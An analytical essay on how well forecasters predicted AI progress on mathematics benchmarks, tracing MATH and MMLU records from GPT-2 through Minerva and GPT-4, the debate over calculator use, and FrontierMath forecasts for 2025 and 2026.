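Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. They used 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. One problem asks how many different pairs Tom can pick from six marbles, three of them yellow and indistinguishable and the others red, green and blue (the answer is 7).

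The mathematics problems are not multiple choice, so guessing adds almost nothing to a model's score. A program compares the model's final answer with the official one, allowing for different ways of writing the same number, and does not check the working. The forecasting rules for mathematics allow developers to train a model on anything except the test problems, whereas the MMLU rules exclude models trained specifically on MMLU data.

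Six university students each tried 20 random problems in an hour, without a calculator. A computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics got 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90% and lost points only through arithmetic mistakes. Each problem was worth five percentage points, so these scores are rough.

The best model scored 6.9%. It was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics exercises. A version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, so a tenfold increase in size was worth about

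(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.28 points

At that rate, a score of 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, so Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that it would require a model with about 10³⁵ parameters, which they called impractical. They concluded that larger models alone would not solve the test in the foreseeable future and that researchers would need better algorithms. Steinhardt, who helped create the dataset, recalled that at least one person called the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

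In one experiment, extra training on Khan Academy exercises and computer-generated problems let the smallest GPT-2 match a model 130 times its size that had not had this training, which pointed to a faster route to higher scores. Another experiment was misleading. When GPT-2 wrote out a full solution before its answer, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because an early mistake led to errors in the rest of the solution.

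### How Minerva raised the record by 43 points in a day

Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the cutoff date for Hypermind's first question. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) explain how they built it from PaLM, Google's general language model. They trained PaLM further on scientific preprints and on web pages containing mathematics, which they cleaned without removing the formulas. They gave the model four worked examples so that it wrote out its reasoning, then had it solve each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers tend to differ.

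The table shows what each step added on MATH and on the STEM subjects of MMLU, where the vote used 16 answers.

| | MATH | Gain | MMLU, STEM subjects | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score before | 6.9% | – | 54.9% | – |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | 1.9 | 58.7% | 3.8 |
| With training on technical text | 33.6% | 24.8 | 63.9% | 5.2 |
| With the majority vote | 50.3% | 16.7 | 75.0% | 11.1 |

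PaLM's 8.8% supports the narrow claim that Hendrycks and colleagues made about scale. PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the best GPT-2, and their trend line would have predicted a score of about 10%. The line predicted the best score poorly because it assumed the method would stay the same, while people trying to set a record can change the method.

Larger models scored higher once they were trained on technical text. With a single answer per problem, the score rose from 14.1% at 8 billion parameters to 27.6% at 62 billion and 33.6% at 540 billion. The largest model outscored the middle one even though it was trained on only a quarter as much of the technical text.

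The technical training added 25 points on MATH but only 5 on MMLU's STEM subjects. Those are a third of the test's 57 subjects, so the gain adds less than two points to the overall score. MMLU also covers law, history and medicine, and no single addition to the training data would help with all of them. The best MMLU score therefore tends to rise when models improve in general, whereas one team working on mathematics can greatly raise the best score on MATH.

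The result depended heavily on when Google released Minerva. The published record had stood at 6.9% since March 2021. If Google had released Minerva a day later, the contest would have resolved at 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high.

A low median was therefore defensible, but the forecasters gave high scores too little probability. According to Planned Obsolescence, they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Few people had tried the test, and scores on another benchmark had jumped before. As a reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out, the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A better forecast would have put a lot of probability near 7% and much more above 30% than Hypermind's did.

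Like Minerva, davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already sold to the public, could beat the median. It scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it.

### The two sets of forecasts

The table shows the median forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The best MATH score for June 2025 is a lower bound from Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which resolved at 94.8% at the end of 2024.

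| Forecaster | When | Target date | MATH median | MATH best | MMLU median | MMLU best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Aug 2021 | Jun 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | Jul 2022 | Jun 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt | Jul 2022 | Jun 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 82% | 86.4% |
| Metaculus | Jul 2022 | Jun 2023 | 74% | 69.6% | 83% | 86.4% |
| Metaculus | Jul 2022 | Jun 2024 | 83% | about 90%? | 88% | 90.04% |
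| Metaculus | Aug 2023 | Jun 2024 | 88.9% | about 90%? | 90.2% | 90.04% |
| Metaculus | Jul 2022 | Jun 2025 | 88% | at least 94.8% | 93% | 93.3% |

The 90% for June 2024 is an estimate based on the 2022 tournament. The tournament's AI experts gave a median forecast of 80% for MATH in 2024, with a 95th percentile of 95%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave the outcome a probability of 21.4%. Interpreting that probability in the same way as the tournament's MMLU figures gives a score of about 89.5%.

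The superforecasters gave the MATH outcome a probability of 9.3%. Their first forecasts had been much worse, with a 95th percentile of 55% for the 2024 score, even though Minerva had already scored 50.3% when they made them. Many of them had apparently not heard of Minerva. The experts' first forecasts were higher, perhaps because they followed the research and heard about Minerva in time.

Hypermind's 2021 median forecast for June 2025 was 52%. This seemed remarkably bold at the time to Steinhardt, who wasn't sure his own range would have reached even 50%. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, three years before the forecast date. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters Steinhardt paid separately, did somewhat better than Hypermind, but still gave about a 75% chance that the record in 2026 would be below 50.3%.

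A forecast's error in points depends on how far the record moved. The next table therefore shows the rise implied by each median forecast as a percentage of the actual rise, so a perfect median forecast would be 100%.

| Forecast | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind for June 2022 | 13% | 44% |
| Hypermind for June 2023 | 72% | 26% |
| Steinhardt for June 2023 | 118% | 77% |
| Metaculus for June 2023 | 123% | 82% |

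Hypermind's forecasters learned from their first miss on MATH but not from the one on MMLU. They had just seen the record on MATH rise by 43 points, which was hard to ignore. Their next median forecast for MATH was 5.5 points too low, further off than Steinhardt's, but he judged their forecast better because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result. His own 10th to 90th percentile range for MATH was 55% to 90%, and the result fell at his 41st percentile.

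The Metaculus crowd became less accurate on MATH as the date approached. The final forecast for June 2023 on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* has a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, so the result of 69.6% fell just below the middle half of the distribution. A dispute over which scores were eligible may explain the error. The record came from an OpenAI paper that also reported a score about ten points higher, achieved with a better way to choose among a model's answers. The higher score didn't count because OpenAI had used training data that the rules excluded, but anyone who expected it to count would have forecast a result near 80%.

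### Why the trend line failed on MATH

A straight line through two MMLU scores would have come within about a point of the June 2023 result. Steinhardt drew the same kind of line for the MATH benchmark, from 6.9% on 5 March 2021 to 50.3% on 30 June 2022. He put the gain at 2.9 points a month, which gives 85.1% for June 2023, more than 15 points above the actual result.

His monthly rate was slightly off. There are 482 days between his two dates, or 15.8 months, so the rate is

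(50.3 − 6.9) / 15.8 ≈ 2.7 points a month

and the line reaches 83.2% after another year. This is still almost 14 points too high. An S-shaped curve does no better. Extending the rise in log-odds, with no floor for guessing, gives 88%.

No curve through these two points could be reliable, since the record did not move for almost 16 months and then rose by 43 points on a single day. The record never rose at the average rate of 2.7 points a month. The same method applied on 29 June 2022 would have given a rate of zero and a forecast of 6.9% for 2023. MMLU's record had risen in several steps by then, so a one-day delay in any of them would hardly have changed the slope.

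As with MMLU, Steinhardt allowed for a slowdown instead of relying on the line. He guessed that the record on MATH would rise at 60% of its earlier rate, which gave him a forecast of 71%. With the corrected rate, the same guess gives 70.0%, less than half a point from the result. The guess of 60% was accurate, as the record rose by 19.3 points that year, or 59% of the earlier rate. This was partly luck, though, because the slowdowns on the benchmarks he looked at varied widely.

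For MATH he also put more weight on specific improvements than he did for MMLU. He thought a better method than majority voting could easily add 8 points, and possibly 25, because Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version solved 43.4% of the problems by majority vote but found a correctly reasoned solution to at least 68% when given 256 attempts at each. He allowed about 5 points for more training data, 3 to 5 for better chain-of-thought prompting, 4 for a better balance between model size and training text, and a couple for a larger model. He expected a gain of 21 points if a large organisation tried to improve on Minerva, but he also saw a 12% chance of a year without significant progress.

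The new record came from a fine-tuned GPT-4. Steinhardt later attributed 8 points of the gain to fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, 5 to the model's size, 4 to a better balance of size and text, and 2 to more data. He subtracted 1 because OpenAI had used less mathematical text than Google. The total is 18, a little less than the actual gain. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4 for others to check this breakdown, but the estimate for fine-tuning has some support, since a similar technique had raised a model's score on easier word problems from 74% to 82%.

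### Should a model be allowed a calculator?

Steinhardt's group estimated that arithmetic errors caused about 30% of Minerva's remaining mistakes, or 15 points. A calculator could fix most of these arithmetic errors, but the rules of the yearly questions didn't specify whether a score obtained with one would count. This became important in August 2023, when a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3%, nearly 15 points above the June record.

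One of the dataset's creators argued that such results should not count. The AMC and the AIME ban calculators, and the students who tried MATH had to work by hand. Many AIME problems also become far easier with a computer, because the answer is a whole number below 1,000 and a program can try every possible answer.

An invented problem shows the difference. It asks for the smallest positive integer *n* for which *n*² + *n* + 41 is not prime. A contestant may notice that 40² + 40 equals 40 × 41, which makes the expression 41 × 41 at *n* = 40, but they still have to rule out every smaller *n*. A short program can find the answer without any insight by testing 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 40.

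Another reader objected that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a neural network could in principle contain one. The creator replied that an exam without calculators still allows mental arithmetic, and that a model with tools is just as clearly distinct from one without. This reply is persuasive if the aim is to measure problem-solving, but a business that wants correct answers would care more about the score with tools. A forecasting question can use either rule, as long as its author states it in advance.

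Whether calculators are allowed matters much less for MMLU. The same creator did not object to them there, since many of the exams MMLU draws on permit them, and most of its subjects involve little arithmetic.

### Two errors or one?

The best scores on MATH and MMLU can depend on the same model, so they are not two separate tests of a forecaster. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that stood in June 2023, and a fine-tuned GPT-4 set the MATH record. If GPT-4 had been released later, both results for June 2023 would probably have been lower. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% on MMLU and about 95% on MATH.

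How strongly the results count against the superforecasters depends on how closely the two outcomes were linked. The superforecasters gave the MATH outcome a 9.3% chance and the MMLU outcome a 7.2% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.093 × 0.072, or about 0.7%, and seeing both happen would be strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress. If a single leap in general ability would cause both, the chance could be as high as 7.2%, and the result could be bad luck. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

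The errors weren't fully dependent either. For June 2023, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast too high a score on MATH and too low a score on MMLU, even though GPT-4 set both records. The MMLU result needed no special preparation, but the MATH result depended on someone fine-tuning the model for mathematics, which Steinhardt thought was not an obvious outcome even in hindsight. The first-year errors were more independent, since Chinchilla set the MMLU record and Minerva set the MATH record.

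In the tournament, the experts and superforecasters made a related error about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts put the chance of an AI system winning gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, some experimental language models solved every problem except the last.

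The AI researcher Paul Christiano also gave only a 4% chance, in February 2022, to an AI solving the hardest problem at any International Math Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on a play-money prediction market, quotes his forecast. In July 2026, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad.

### FrontierMath and the 2025 survey

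By the end of 2024, the best scores on MATH were too high to leave much to forecast, and attention moved to FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* explains that the benchmark's 300 questions range from advanced undergraduate level to problems that challenge Fields Medalists. Epoch AI invited about forty mathematics students and specialists to MIT, divided them into eight teams, and gave them four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer questions than the teams did collectively.

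In a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 353 people forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year. Their median forecast was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

The best score was 2% when the survey began, but it rose while people were still answering. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and later respondents could start from there, so the forecast is less impressive than it looks next to 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the result before this announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall median was therefore accurate partly because early and late forecasts erred in opposite directions.

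Those figures could be percentages of the result or percentage points. If they are percentages of the result, the early median was about 28%, which was much more accurate than Hypermind's first forecast for MATH. If they are percentage points, the median was about 11%, and the forecasters had again predicted only about a quarter of the eventual score.

The starting and final scores also came from different testers. OpenAI measured the 25% itself, while the survey took the final score from Epoch AI, whose own best result for o3 was 18.7%. If OpenAI's method had still given scores a few points higher, the final score measured that way would have been above 40.7%.

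Many respondents also gave an 80% interval, and 76.5% of the 132 valid intervals contained the result. That suggests good calibration, but all of these intervals were forecasts of the same score. If the best model had scored 60%, many of them would have missed.

Other forecasters overestimated the effect of o3's jump. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7% in February 2025, from 15 forecasters, and Metaculus displayed 43.4% at another time. Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey expected a score clearly above 50%. About a quarter of the problems are at research level, so he thought a model that could solve the rest might score 75%. He later decided that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to what a model can solve, partly because a model can guess the answers to some hard problems from an informal argument.

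### What forecasters expected for 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a new round of the survey. Its mathematics question is about Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* asks the same question. In May 2026 its traders gave these probabilities for the best score by the end of the year:

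| Best score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 12% |
| 50% to 60% | 15% |
| 60% to 70% | 30% |
| 70% to 80% | 27% |
| 80% to 90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

The traders' median forecast is about 68%, up from 64% in February. The question resolves on the highest score reported by 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI releases an updated version of Tier 4 that is about as hard, the score on that version counts, so the traders also had to account for the possibility that the problems would change.

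In May, Manifold traders put the chance of a score of at least 80% at 16%. In mid-June, traders in a different Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put it at 98.9%. A price that high suggests that a model had already reached 80% or was about to, in which case the May median was at least 12 points too low. Traders in the June market also gave a 99% chance to a score of at least 80% on FrontierMath's easier Tiers 1 to 3. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, so there is no result to compare with the 143 forecasters' predictions.

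In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, estimated about an 80% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. She gave about a 20% chance that one would write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she counts the Olympiad forecast as settled in July and the paper as achieved "in spirit". AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the papers. She concludes that AI progress in mathematics is well ahead of her predictions. Most of the evidence for that comes from the paper forecast, because she had expected the Olympiad result.

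### Better forecasters or easier questions?

The forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate than those for 2022. The forecasters had now seen scores on MATH rise from 7% to 95% in less than four years, so a low starting score no longer seemed like a reason to expect slow progress.

The forecasters were also different people. The 2025 survey mostly attracted readers of AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such a group is less likely to underestimate progress, whatever its skill. However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. *2025 in AI predictions* also reviews predictions about 2025 from the preceding years and finds that most of them overestimated AI, though people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from it.

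The FrontierMath median was also one of the survey's most accurate forecasts. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the actual result was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software problems, the median was seven points too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a later panel of experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score in 2026 on a hard programming test. Recent results suggest that the panel repeated the errors of 2021 and that its forecast was much too low.

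On the mathematics tests, forecasts made just after a jump were more accurate than forecasts made before it. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was far too low before Minerva, but within six points of the result afterwards. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast moved much closer to the result once respondents knew o3's score. In May 2026, the Tier 4 traders gave only a 16% chance to a score of at least 80%. The following month, traders in another market considered such a score almost certain. The next year's score is easier to forecast once the new level is known, so the good forecasts for 2023 and 2025 are only weak evidence that anyone has learned to predict the jumps.
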